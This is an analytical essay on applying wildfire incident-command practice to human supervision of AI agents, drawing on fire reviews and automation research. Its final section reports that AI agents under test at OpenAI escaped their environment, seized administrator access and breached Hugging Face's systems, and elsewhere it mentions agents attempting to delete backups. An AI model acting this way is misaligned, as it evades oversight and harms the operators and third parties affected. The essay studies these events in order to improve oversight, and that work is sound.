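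A second, smaller handover came at 3:58 p.m., when the air supervisor left abruptly. The replacement was already busy guiding tanker aircraft and received a very brief update that omitted the locations of the crews on the ground. By then the hotshots were leaving the burned area where they had been safe. At 4:39 the new air supervisor heard a broken radio call and assumed it came from a crew protecting houses. The hotshots deployed their fire shelters soon after 4:42.

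The official reports disagree about how well the fire was managed. The *Yarnell Hill Fire Serious Accident Investigation Report* (2013), published in September, judged the managers' decisions reasonable and found no violations of policy. Two months later, Wildland Fire Associates reported that the state had skipped an analysis that its own policy required after a first attempt to control a fire failed, and that neither commander had conveyed a coherent plan that everyone understood. The regulator proposed a single $7,000 penalty for planning failures that included the missing action plan. The two reports agree about the weather and the fire's behaviour. They differ partly because the September investigators tried to explain how events looked to the people involved, while the regulator had to decide whether an employer had broken safety rules.

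The 10:22 transfer was probably not a direct cause of the deaths, because more than six hours passed before the fire reached the crew. The crew was in immediate danger because it left the burned area just as a storm turned the fire towards it. But the incomplete team had nobody to hand out maps, and Wildland Fire Associates thought a map would have helped the crew judge the distance to a ranch, one of its safety zones. The air handover happened closer to the deaths. A supervisor who knew where the crew was might have recognised the call sooner, though only three minutes remained.

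Two fires can't show how much danger a handover adds, because investigators rarely study the many handovers that go well. But they do suggest that a person taking over a group of AI agents needs to know which agents and staff never received the current plan, and that replacing a lower-level supervisor needs the same care as replacing the commander.

### Why automation is harder to take over from

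The commanders who arrived at these fires were experienced firefighters taking over from other firefighters, but someone who takes over from an automated system may not have done the work for months. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including rare situations they did not foresee. These situations need more skill than routine work, but the operator gets less practice because the machine does the routine work.

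Bainbridge also pointed out that operators who control a process by hand build a picture of its recent state, which helps them predict what it will do next. A person who has only been watching has to build that picture after the alarm sounds. People also can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

Experiments support much of this. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers do two flight tasks by hand while an automated system checked for engine faults. The volunteers noticed only 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when its reliability varied. In a second experiment, people who only had to monitor the system performed well, so the problem was worst for people who also had other work,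 as most incident commanders do.

Taking over also takes time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A commander who takes over from 20 agents will usually need many minutes, because it takes longer to understand what each agent has changed than to understand the road ahead.

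The evidence on lost skills is more mixed. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. This is a concern for incident command, which consists mostly of keeping track of a situation and noticing when information is wrong.

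### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it. In their view, "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires. They add that this could become a loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, agents will learn to produce smooth summaries that discourage questions.

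This is a position paper with no new experiments. The evidence it cites for the first step is fairly good, since studies in several fields have found that people who rely on automation pay less attention and practise less. The evidence about agents is weaker. Some of it comes from developers who report that supervising coding agents is dull and leaves them out of touch with the code. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising a cyber defence. The training loop is a reasonable prediction, which the paper describes as potential.

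The evidence also doesn't establish that overseeing agents erodes people's skills. If doctors get worse at finding growths because software finds them, the cause may be delegating the work rather than overseeing it. Someone who oversees agents for part of the week and does the same work by hand for the rest might lose little skill. The best test would follow two groups of security staff for a year, one supervising agents full-time and the other alternating with manual work, and then have both take over the response to a simulated attack without warning.

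Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. This distinction is fair, but people could still adapt, even if it is harder.

Their practical suggestions are worth adopting even if the slogan is too strong. Supervisors could regularly do the task without AI. They could also write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it does not anchor them. Organisations could plant known errors in agents' output and give anyone who misses them a break or retraining. The authors concede that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers might misuse the data.

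They also recommend rotating supervisors, which would limit approval fatigue and put a fresh person in charge. But every rotation adds a handover. A 24-hour incident would have 11 handovers with two-hour shifts, but only one with 12-hour shifts. Short shifts therefore make sense only if the handovers are good.

### A handover for a group of agents

Consider the hypothetical water utility at 8:20 on Sunday morning, five hours after the ransomware appeared. The head of security has supervised four responding agents since 3:30 and needs sleep, so the head of IT is taking over. A handover sheet could look like this:

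| Item | What the outgoing supervisor hands over | What the incoming supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Keep the water safe and flowing, keep the ransomware out of the plant, and restore billing by 7 a.m. on Monday, in that order | Repeats them and asks what would justify changing the order |
| Running tasks | The first agent has isolated 7 laptops. The second has scanned 96 of the other 143. The third needs another 50 minutes to copy the server logs. The fourth is building a new billing server | Compares the list with the register and the processes actually running |
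| Permissions and expiry | The first agent may isolate 13 more laptops until 9:10. Its power to disable an administrator's account expired at 4:12 | Decides before 9:10 whether to renew either power |
| Scheduled actions | At 9:00 the fourth agent will erase the old billing server | Suspends this until the logs are safely copied |
| Irreversible steps taken | Two infected laptops were erased at 5:40, and the copy of one disk failed | Tells the investigators which evidence is gone |
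| Open uncertainties | Nobody knows how the intruder got the administrator's password, or whether the 3:20 connection to a pump controller was part of the attack | Asks the plant's operator what the pump has done since |
| Moment authority passes | 8:40, once the head of IT accepts aloud | Confirms that the head of security's account can no longer direct the agents |

Two of these items have no close equivalent on the ICS 201. A scheduled program will carry out an order at nine o'clock even if everyone has forgotten it, which a fire crew would not do. In this example, the program would have removed the old server before the third agent finished copying its logs. Permissions also expire at a set minute, so a new supervisor who had not been told would lose the defence against spreading ransomware half an hour into the job.

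Software should fill in the running tasks, permissions and scheduled actions from the control system's records. The agents could draft a summary, labelled as their own account. People should write the objectives and uncertainties themselves. Weick describes a spoken routine that some crew leaders use for this. The leader explains what they think the crew faces, what it should do, why, and what to watch for, then asks the others to respond, which gives the incoming supervisor a chance to say that something does not make sense.

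Agents can make many changes during a briefing. If the four agents each make one change every 30 seconds, they will make 160 changes in 20 minutes, and the sheet will be wrong before the head of IT has finished reading it. The head of security should therefore pause any work that can safely wait, which at the utility means everything except isolating infected laptops. Fire commanders can't pause a fire during a handover, so a handover involving agents can be safer in this respect.

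At 8:40 the program that controls permissions should switch all four agents from the head of security to the head of IT at the same time. It should refuse any instruction from the head of security that arrives later, even one sent at 8:39, and show it to the head of IT, who can reissue it. Existing assignments should continue, since cancelling them would leave the laptops undefended. Unused approvals for risky actions should lapse, because the person who gave them can no longer reconsider them. The staff, the plant's operator and any outside company helping with the response need to hear about the change. The head of security should stay for another half hour to answer questions, but without any power over the agents.

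Sometimes there is no time for a full handover. If the head of security collapses, the replacement can start by suspending every irreversible action, announcing who is in command, and finding out what the agents will do in the next ten minutes, and leave the full sheet until later.

When the handover is from an agent at fault, the commander can't rely on that agent for a briefing, so the operator has to reconstruct the same items from logs. Scheduled actions are especially dangerous in this case, because a task the agent set up earlier could run hours after everyone believes the agent has stopped.

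### Handing command to an agent

Command can also pass from a person to an agent. Suppose a storm cuts the link between the water utility's plant and its head office during the attack, or the only qualified manager has been awake for 30 hours. An agent on the plant's computers would still be working and would have more information about the attack than anyone who could be woken. An exhausted person can make terrible decisions, so requiring a human to decide could sometimes do more harm than letting the agent do it.

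Existing wildfire doctrine does not allow a person to transfer command to an AI agent. The standards from the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) define the incident commander as a single individual who has the required qualifications and is responsible to the agency administrator, the official in charge of the land or agency. These standards were written for people and could be changed, but whether they should be is an open question.

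One reason to refuse to give an agent command is that it can't be held accountable for the result. It can supply a record of its decisions, perhaps a better one than an exhausted manager could, but it can't lose its job, compensate anyone or be taken to court. Its explanations to an inquiry may also not match what caused its actions. If the town's water ran out, residents would still want to know who had put the agent in charge and why.

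Supporters could reply that accountability matters only because it leads to good decisions, so residents should prefer an agent that makes better decisions than a tired manager. This is a serious argument for tasks where people can measure success, such as isolating infected laptops. It is much weaker for command, which includes choosing between harms. An attack might force a choice between cutting off a hospital's water for an hour and risking contamination in a whole district. There is no agreed way to score that choice, and residents have given authority over it to officials they can question and remove.

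Tasks, including difficult ones, can pass to an agent, but command should stay with a named person. If communications fail, the agent can work under orders given in advance. At the water utility, it could keep isolating laptops within its limit and leave the pumps under the plant operator's control. The utility should list who takes command if the first person can't be reached, and the agent should keep trying to contact them through every available channel. If the manager in command is exhausted, another human should take over, perhaps one borrowed from a neighbouring utility under an agreement signed beforehand. If nobody is available, the manager can reduce the number of agents and decisions to what one tired person can handle.

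Even with this arrangement, if nobody can reach the plant for two days, a manager at head office commands in name only, and the agent's choices within its orders will determine much of what happens. The limits and expiry times matter most in that case. When the agent's authority expires, it should stop taking new actions and hand over any equipment it runs. The attack could then spread further than if the agent had continued. The utility has to decide before the storm whether it prefers that risk to an agent that keeps extending its own authority.

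## What after-action reports on fires and disasters found

The rules for handovers, refusals and head counts mostly exist because investigators studied a response that had gone wrong. They usually use an after-action review to establish what the responders planned, what happened, why, and what should change. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) traces this method to the US Army in the 1970s. Emergency services have copied it, some more carefully than others, and their reports are a large part of the evidence on how ICS performs in a disaster.

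A crew can hold a review beside its engine in twenty minutes, but after a disaster several groups often conduct reviews at once. They may include officers of the department that fought the fire, consultants hired by the government, or a legislative committee. One incident manager told Donahue and Tuohy that the reports differ so much that "sometimes you wonder if people were on the same incident".

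### Learning and blame

The hardest part of a review is explaining why something happened. Suppose a fire crew runs out of water because its tanker never arrived. Reviewers who stop there will recommend buying another tanker. If they ask why the tanker never arrived, they may learn that the command post had moved and nobody told the driver, in which case a second tanker would also have gone to the wrong place.

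Often only the people involved can explain what went wrong, and they have reasons to keep quiet. Donahue and Tuohy found that agencies and their leaders feared punishment for admitting mistakes, so their reports left out the details that would have made a lesson useful. They suggested aviation as a model. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of dangerous events to a system that NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up, and the FAA has promised not to use a report to punish the person who sent it.

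Bereaved families want to know who decided what, and confidentiality can keep that from them. One inquiry can't easily both preserve confidentiality and give families those answers, which is partly why the two official reports on the Yarnell Hill fire disagreed.

After-action reports also have limits as evidence. Agencies rarely write formal reports on responses that went smoothly, and reviewers know how the event ended, which makes a bad decision look more obvious than it was at the time. The reports therefore show how ICS can fail, but not how often it does.

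When reviewers find confusion over command, the responders may have ignored the doctrine, or the doctrine may have been wrong for the event. Software might make AI agents follow doctrine more reliably than people do, but that would help only in the first case.

### Hurricane Katrina

Katrina hit the Gulf coast on August 29, 2005, and flooding stranded thousands of people in New Orleans. FEMA had published the first NIMS document only the year before. The White House's 2006 review, quoted by Donahue and Tuohy, found that federal command centres had unclear and overlapping roles and that staff sent to the field often lacked even a basic understanding of ICS. The House select committee, in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), found that command had broken down at all levels of government. It blamed lost communications, poor information about conditions on the ground, and shortages of staff, training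 and money.

A fire chief who worked in New Orleans told Donahue and Tuohy that you couldn't go two blocks without running into somebody's command post. Everyone assumed the posts would eventually join into a larger structure, but nobody knew how to make that happen.

Most of this was a failure to apply the doctrine. ICS has a procedure for joining separate commands, but people who have never practised it are unlikely to manage it in a flooded city. Two other problems arose because conditions that ICS depends on were missing. A commander must be able to talk to the responders, and the storm had destroyed much of the region's communications network. Someone must also have the legal authority to appoint a commander. The mayor, the governor and the President each had their own powers, and a unified command could only work if their governments agreed to it.

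Moynihan points out in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* that none of the reviews after Katrina questioned the basic wisdom of using ICS, although responders had not used it successfully. This was reasonable, since many staff had barely learned the system and so had not tested it fairly. But if reviewers attribute every failure to poor application, no disaster can ever be evidence against the doctrine. A better test is whether a well-trained team could have followed the rules under the same conditions. In New Orleans, such a team could have set up fewer command posts, but it still would have had no radio network.

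### Maui

The fire that destroyed Lahaina, Maui, on August 8, 2023, killed about 100 people. Hawaii's attorney general hired the Fire Safety Research Institute to investigate. In 2024 the institute reported finding no evidence that officials had prepared for the dangerous weather, despite days of warnings. It also reported that poor planning had hindered the evacuation.

There were also problems with command. Nash's *The Incident Command System*, a student paper, cites an account in which the police, the fire department and the state emergency agency worked together but had no centralised command in the early phase, which made coordination harder. This evidence is second-hand and can't support much on its own, though it resembles what happened elsewhere. If the account is right, the agencies failed to apply unified command. The lack of preparation is a different kind of problem, because ICS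 organises people once an emergency begins and does little for a town that has not planned its evacuation.

### The Los Angeles fires of January 2025

Ignorance of ICS is a less likely explanation in Los Angeles, because the city's fire department helped design it. At about 10:30 a.m. on January 7, 2025, a fire started in the mountains above Pacific Palisades, a district on the city's western edge. Winds gusted to between 60 and 90 miles an hour. The fire killed 12 people and destroyed 6,837 structures.

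The Los Angeles Fire Department's *Palisades Fire After-Action Review Report* (2025) covers the preparations and the initial response. It draws on nearly 100 interviews, radio traffic, photographs and video. According to the review, the fire overran the staging area within 30 minutes of the first dispatch. The command post moved twice, and the fire eventually threatened all three sites. For several hours nobody had clearly defined the organisation. When commanders created more branches and divisions, the crews already at work did not know about the change or whom they reported to.

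| What happened | What the doctrine asks for | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Some senior officers redirected crews that already had assignments | Each crew takes assignments from one supervisor | Application |
| The operations chief worked for more than 18 hours without relief and became mainly a radio operator | Fresh commanders, and more supervisors as the response grows | Application |
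| Key command posts stayed empty because some chiefs fell back on the work of their earlier ranks | The next level up does the work of any unfilled post | Partly doctrine, since this rule gives more work to people who are already overloaded |
| Mobile phone service failed for hours, and canyons blocked radio signals | One communications plan for everybody | Both |
| The fire spread faster than the organisation could grow | Start small and add posts as the task requires | Mainly doctrine |

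The last problem matters most for AI agents. The Pacific Palisades fire needed a large organisation before the first officers had finished setting up a small one. Nearly twenty years earlier, an incident manager had told Donahue and Tuohy that responders naturally add structure as an incident grows, but don't know what to do when it "starts out big". An incident involving AI agents could easily start out big, because several hundred copies of an agent can act within the first minute.

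One remedy is to start with the full command structure and close the positions that prove unnecessary. The department's reviewers recommended something similar. They wanted senior officers available on dangerous days to fill command positions immediately, and plans made in advance that set the organisation, command post and evacuation routes for each vulnerable area. A company could likewise decide who will supervise its responding agents, and create their accounts, before any attack.

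The department had also weakened one of its own advance orders. A committee had worked out how many crews the city needed on days of high fire danger. The instructions originally listed what the department "shall" deploy, but a later version listed what it should "consider" deploying, which left the decision to one person. The reviewers found that this decision rested overwhelmingly on perceived financial constraints. Dispatchers then sent a response suited to normal or moderate conditions, although 27 units would have been usual in such dangerous weather. Limits on AI agents could erode in the same way. If a manager under pressure to restore service can reinterpret a limit during an incident, the manager decides how much it restrains the agent.

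Some of the doctrine worked well. Chief officers who explained their intent and left the detailed tasks to their crews were mostly successful. Crews that had set trigger points adapted better as conditions changed. On the second day, the city's management team handed over to a state team with a written incident action plan, and the reviewers judged the transition well executed. But they also found that when the organisation was unclear, crews relied too much on their own initiative, and their actions did not help the overall effort.

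Keeping track of people was also difficult. In the first hour, someone reported a firefighter down. The commander ordered a head count and the crews completed it, but nobody ever identified or found an injured firefighter. The report may have been mistaken, but the reviewers couldn't establish what had happened.

Other agencies had similar trouble. Los Angeles County (2025) hired the McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, to review alerts and evacuations in the January fires. The firm found that the county's policies on evacuation orders were outdated, contradictory and unclear about who was responsible for issuing them. Departments in the unified command also used different technology and could not see the same information, according to slides from the county's *Los Angeles Windstorm and Fire Event Alert and Evacuations After Action Review*. The city's police had little experience working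 with outside agencies in a disaster, according to Firehouse. ABC7's *LAPD's response during Palisades Fire was marked by miscommunication, confusion, report says* quotes an official who found that several incident management teams had been running the police operation.

ICS can't establish who has the legal power to order an evacuation. The county needed to specify that in its policies beforehand but had not done so clearly.

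### How the fire department edited its report

The fire department published its review on October 8, 2025. In December, the Los Angeles Times reported that edits had downplayed the failures of city and department leaders. The newspaper had compared seven drafts with the final version, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Times Karen Bass Directed Water Down of Palisades Fire Report* (2026). Goldberg's *After-Action CA Wildfire Report Watered Down to Protect Top Brass, Chief Says* reported that the review's author refused to endorse the published text and called it "highly unprofessional and inconsistent with our established standards". Jaime Moore, who became fire chief in November, admitted in January 2026 that the edits had reduced criticism of the department's leadership.

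The Times reported that Mayor Karen Bass had directed the changes, but her office denied it, according to FOX 11's *Bass' office denies altering Palisades Fire after-action report*. Moore declined to investigate who had made them.

The published text still has two accounts of how the department decided how many crews to deploy. According to the list of challenges, it "balanced fiscal responsibility with proper preparation", but according to the recommendations, perceived financial constraints overwhelmingly determined the choice. Anyone who read only the list of challenges would be misled about why the department chose as it did.

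The review also barely mentioned a small fire that crews had put out nearby on January 1, which rekindled six days later as the Palisades fire. According to FireRescue1, the Times found that a battalion chief had ordered firefighters to roll up their hoses and leave even though they complained that the ground was still smouldering. At least one chief in the department's risk management section knew about the complaints for months. Moore has since asked the Fire Safety Research Institute to include the earlier fire in its independent analysis.

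The Office of Councilwoman Monica Rodriguez argued that after-action reports must be independent, because in-house reviews under political appointees make accountability optional. This is convincing, but outside reviewers may still not examine individual decisions. The McChrystal Group interviewed 147 people for a review that, according to Los Angeles County, "was not intended to investigate or assess blame".

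An AI company that reviews its own agent's behaviour has the same conflict of interest as the Los Angeles Fire Department, and outsiders have fewer ways to find out what it changed in its review. The department released its drafts in response to a public records request, according to a notice on its website, *Palisades After-Action Review Report* (2025). Private companies generally don't have to answer such requests. If an AI company's contract required it to keep every draft and give copies to the victims' investigator, the company would have less to gain from softening the final version.

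### What researchers found about ICS

Academic researchers have fewer reasons to protect a department. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001) studied one fire department's use of ICS and asked why such a bureaucratic system worked in fast-changing emergencies. They gave three reasons. Commanders could change the structure quickly, for example by moving authority to whoever knew most about the problem, or by pulling everyone back and starting again with a new plan. Firefighters could improvise within limits that everyone understood. Commanders and crews also worked constantly to keep a shared picture of the incident. Nash quotes Bigley and Roberts's conclusion that organisations based on ICS "may perform more reliably under extreme conditions" than others.

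The word "may" is justified because the study covered a single department, whose members already knew the system and one another, and included no comparison with a department that organised its work differently. The study explains how ICS can succeed, but it does not show that a hospital or a software company would get the same effect by copying the organisation chart.

The most useful study of those limits is *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), which drew on nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search and rescue teams. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre found that ICS worked best when the people using it belonged to a community, the demands on them were routine, and few new groups or ways of working emerged during the disaster. They saw ICS as a way to coordinate organisations and a partial solution, and predicted that the federal plan to manage every disaster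 with it would probably not succeed as intended.

All nine disasters involved the same kind of federal team, so the findings may not apply equally to a drought or an epidemic. The conditions also help explain why wildfire agencies like ICS so much. Their crews train to common standards and fight fires every summer. Much of the praise for the system has come from people who work under those conditions. *The Incident Command System* (Cole, 2000), for example, reported a 25-year evaluation by California practitioners, who were well placed to describe how the system worked but had also built their careers on it.

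Another criticism is that ICS was better before the government tried to make it universal. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that later revisions simplified it and let important management functions atrophy. If so, some apparent failures of ICS are failures of the simplified NIMS version. This is difficult to test because nobody can rerun the same disaster under a different version of ICS.

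### Command or networks

Critics of ICS often go further and argue that no one person can command the response to a large disaster. A hurricane response involves cities, counties, hospitals, power companies, charities and neighbours with boats. Most are legally independent, and no official has authority over all of them. They coordinate by sharing information, making agreements and relying on people they already know. On this view, a commander can run the search of a collapsed building, but the response as a whole is a network, and planners who insist on a single hierarchy will neglect the meetings and liaison staff that the network depends on.

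*The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2008) treats ICS as a hierarchy imposed on a network. A commander has formal authority over organisations that can still contest it or withhold their cooperation, so the response also depends on trust between them. The evidence comes from case studies of responses ranging from forest fires to Katrina. These are good for tracing how coordination succeeded or failed, but the cases differ in too many ways to show how much difference the structure made.

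Defenders of incident command reply that people on the ground still need someone to make decisions. A network of independent organisations has no obvious way to choose between two requests for the last helicopter. Donahue and Tuohy agree that successful management needs collaboration and flexibility, but argue that it "cannot be achieved anarchically" and requires shared conventions. The police and fire departments in New York on September 11 were a network in the critics' sense, and they failed to pass on information that could have saved lives.

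The disagreement is partly about scale. Defenders of ICS usually have in mind a task with a clear boundary and a body that has the authority to run it, and ICS works well there, while critics are usually thinking about the disaster as a whole. FIRESCOPE's designers saw the difference, so they built a separate system for sharing crews among fires. Organisations could reasonably use command within each operation and negotiate with each other, but someone would still have to decide which matters can't wait for negotiation.

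Researchers know more about what is wrong with command than about how to run a network. *Pathways of representation in network governance* (2022) used interviews, case studies and official incident reports to examine which arrangements gave affected organisations a voice in ten of the 2017 wildfires that crossed the most jurisdictions. This matters because organisations with no say may stop cooperating, but giving them a voice doesn't necessarily put out the fire sooner.

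For AI agents, the critics are probably right about incidents that spread between companies. If an agent at fault has entered forty companies' systems, no incident commander can order all forty to disconnect. Each company can command its own defence, but the companies need a way to exchange warnings within minutes. Responding agents could help by sending a technical description of the attack to all forty at once and checking each reply.

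AI agents would be less useful for deciding who gets scarce help. Donahue and Tuohy found that emergency operations centres often failed because agencies sent delegates who had no power to make decisions. An agent that represents a company at such a meeting is likely to have the same problem, and giving it the power to commit the company's staff and money would create a worse one.

### Why the same lessons come back

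Donahue and Tuohy wanted to know why reviews kept finding the same faults. They read reports on major incidents from the previous two decades and spent a day with eleven experienced incident managers. The managers named the same recurring problems as the reports, in command, communications, planning, resources and public information. Donahue and Tuohy acknowledge that their method was informal and subjective. They also had no figures for how often agencies had fixed a problem, because a lesson that everyone has learned no longer appears in reports.

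Still, some complaints recur decades apart. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, reviewers complained that the command post had been in three places within the first few hours, and reviewers in Los Angeles made the same complaint thirty years later.

The managers blamed politicians, who lose interest before the report appears, and agencies, which think that another department's disaster has little to do with them. They also said that writing the report makes people feel they have learned something, so they never practise the new procedure and go back to the old one under stress, and that exercises tend to punish mistakes, which teaches people to avoid exercises. A chief from Oklahoma City admitted that after the bombing his department had expected to be ready for its next major incident, but then had the same problems again.

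Within eighteen months of the Columbine school shooting in 1999, police tactical teams throughout the country had changed how they respond to a gunman. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study attributed this speed to demands from frightened parents, the police's admission that they had handled the shooting wrongly, and a national police network that sent the new procedure to every department. By contrast, fire departments took five years and many deaths to set up teams for rescuing trapped firefighters, although many in the field already knew the teams were needed.

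Birkland concluded in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* that disaster reports do not often lead to real learning, because officials tend to produce them quickly to show that they are doing something. In Los Angeles, Moore said in December 2025 that the department had adopted about three quarters of the review's 42 recommendations, according to Firehouse's *Edits to Palisades Fire After-Action Report Raise Questions* (2025). That would be quick progress, but the department was assessing itself, and adopting a recommendation can mean anything from issuing a memo to training every captain. A better test is whether commanders set up a clear command structure in the first hour of the next large fire.

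### Which conditions AI agents could meet

AI agents could avoid some of these obstacles to learning. An operator can give a corrected instruction to a thousand agents in a minute, while a fire department has to retrain people over several shifts, and some miss the exercise because they are off duty. Agents can also rehearse a rare emergency thousands of times in simulation, which would make it more routine for them than it could be for a human crew.

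A wrong lesson would reach every agent as quickly as a right one, and there would be no sceptical veteran to ignore it. Rehearsal helps only if the simulation resembles the real event, and the worst disasters are often ones nobody thought to simulate. An instruction may not change an agent's behaviour in situations its author did not have in mind, much as firefighters return to old habits under stress.

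The conditions that Buck and colleagues identified are harder to meet. Agents from a single supplier can share terms and procedures, but agents from five suppliers may have little in common. People come to trust a colleague after working together for several seasons, and they could come to rely on an agent in a similar way. But the supplier may replace the agent's underlying model overnight, and the old version's record is only weak evidence about the new one. A company that wants its staff to rely on agents in an emergency should keep using the version they trained with until the replacement has been through the same exercises.

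Credentials can keep uninvited agents out of a company's systems, which would limit one kind of improvisation by newcomers. But customers, neighbouring companies or volunteers could still set their own agents to work on the problem, much as people with boats joined the rescue in New Orleans on their own initiative.

The most awkward problem comes from Bigley and Roberts's finding that ICS was flexible partly because authority could move to whoever understood the situation best. During a cyber attack, that may be an AI agent. If people let authority move to the agent, they lose the control that the command structure was supposed to provide, but holding it to orders given in advance gives up some of the flexibility that made ICS work for firefighters. A supervisor can reduce that loss by asking the agent what it would do and then giving the order personally, but only when there is time to ask.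 An organisation that uses ICS for agents should therefore expect a more rigid system than the one Bigley and Roberts admired.

### Evidence for a review when the responder is software

Reviewers of a fire rely heavily on interviews with the responders. An AI agent's explanations are much less reliable than theirs, and the agent may not remember the incident. The operator therefore has to record from the start the information that people would normally supply from memory.

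| Record to keep | What reviewers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model and its settings | Whether they are testing the same agent that acted |
| The agent's instructions and permissions at each moment | What it had orders to do, and whether anyone changed them |
| Everything it read, including web pages and other agents' messages | Whether false or planted text misled it |
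| Each action and the affected system's response, in a log the agent can't alter | What it did, and whether the action worked |
| What the supervisor's screen displayed, with every order and approval | What a person could have known in time to intervene |
| The agent's own notes and explanations | Possible causes to test against the other records |

People often forget to consider what the supervisor's screen showed. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarms before the 2003 blackout, and if investigators had known only the state of the power lines, the operators would have looked merely negligent. Similarly, a supervisor who approved an AI agent's harmful action may have seen a one-line summary that left out the harm.

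All the logs need to use the same clock. If the clock of one of the hospital's two agents had been 40 seconds slow, reviewers might have concluded that the wrong agent started undoing the other's work. The operator should record any known clock errors instead of correcting the original logs.

The volume of records is another difficulty. If 200 agents each act once every ten seconds, they will perform more than 1.7 million actions in a day. Reviewers will need software to search the records, and they should also read a random sample themselves, because a search finds only what someone thought to look for. The records may include patients' files and working passwords, so the operator should restrict access without deleting the originals.

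With good records, reviewers could put the same version of the agent back into a copy of the situation and change one thing at a time, which fire investigators cannot do. If the agent disconnects the server only when it reads a certain email, the email was probably the cause. Reviewers could then check whether a corrected instruction prevents the mistake.

Reviewers would have to repeat the test many times, because an agent may act differently on each run. Suppose it makes the mistake in 3% of runs. Even if correcting the instruction had no effect, the chance of 100 runs without a mistake would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. For 300 runs, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. Reviewers also need continued access to the model. If the supplier hosts the model and withdraws it three months later, they can no longer repeat the event, so the contract should require the supplier to keep that version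 available until the review is complete.

Replaying the incident explains the agent's part, but reviewers still have to ask people why the agent had those permissions, who was supposed to be watching, and whether anyone had complained before. An engineer who warned that an agent was ignoring its limits is in much the same position as the firefighters who reported smouldering ground on January 1. A confidential channel like the one in aviation would help reviewers hear from that engineer. It should also accept reports of near misses, such as an agent's attempt to delete the backups that failed only because its password had expired.

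Investigators should have access to the logs themselves. The operator could send a copy to an outside body every few minutes during the incident, before anyone knows who the evidence will embarrass.

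## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, though no person had told them to. Both companies have published accounts of how their staff responded. The incident can show whether the problems that ICS was designed to prevent also arose here, but not how well ICS works against AI agents, because neither company says that it used ICS.

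Much of the record is in a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour. OpenAI was then still reviewing how its own staff had responded. The staff's response has therefore had less outside scrutiny than the models' behaviour, and OpenAI, like any organisation that reviews itself, has an interest in a mild account of it.

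### What each company noticed and did

The table combines OpenAI's report with the disclosure that Hugging Face published on July 16. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and responders traced this to a security evaluation | On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation |
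| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Nothing new | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| About July 13 | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It cut off the intruder's access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose | It published its disclosure, having reported the intrusion to law enforcement |
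| July 17 | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's incident | It asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| July 19 | At 12:03 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | At 17:37 responders began stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |
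| July 21 | Nothing new | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the decision to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That criticism is fair for May and June, but in early July OpenAI did act and then restarted too soon. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes part of the criticism, listing weak escalation of early warnings among the causes.

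Thin weekend staffing may have slowed both companies, but neither has said how many people were on duty. June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays. The alert on July 19 came at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on a Saturday, and the company appears not to have noticed until the Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

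### Whether the agents were too fast

In this incident, the AI agents mostly did not act faster than people could decide, although the case for giving agents orders in advance depends on their doing so.

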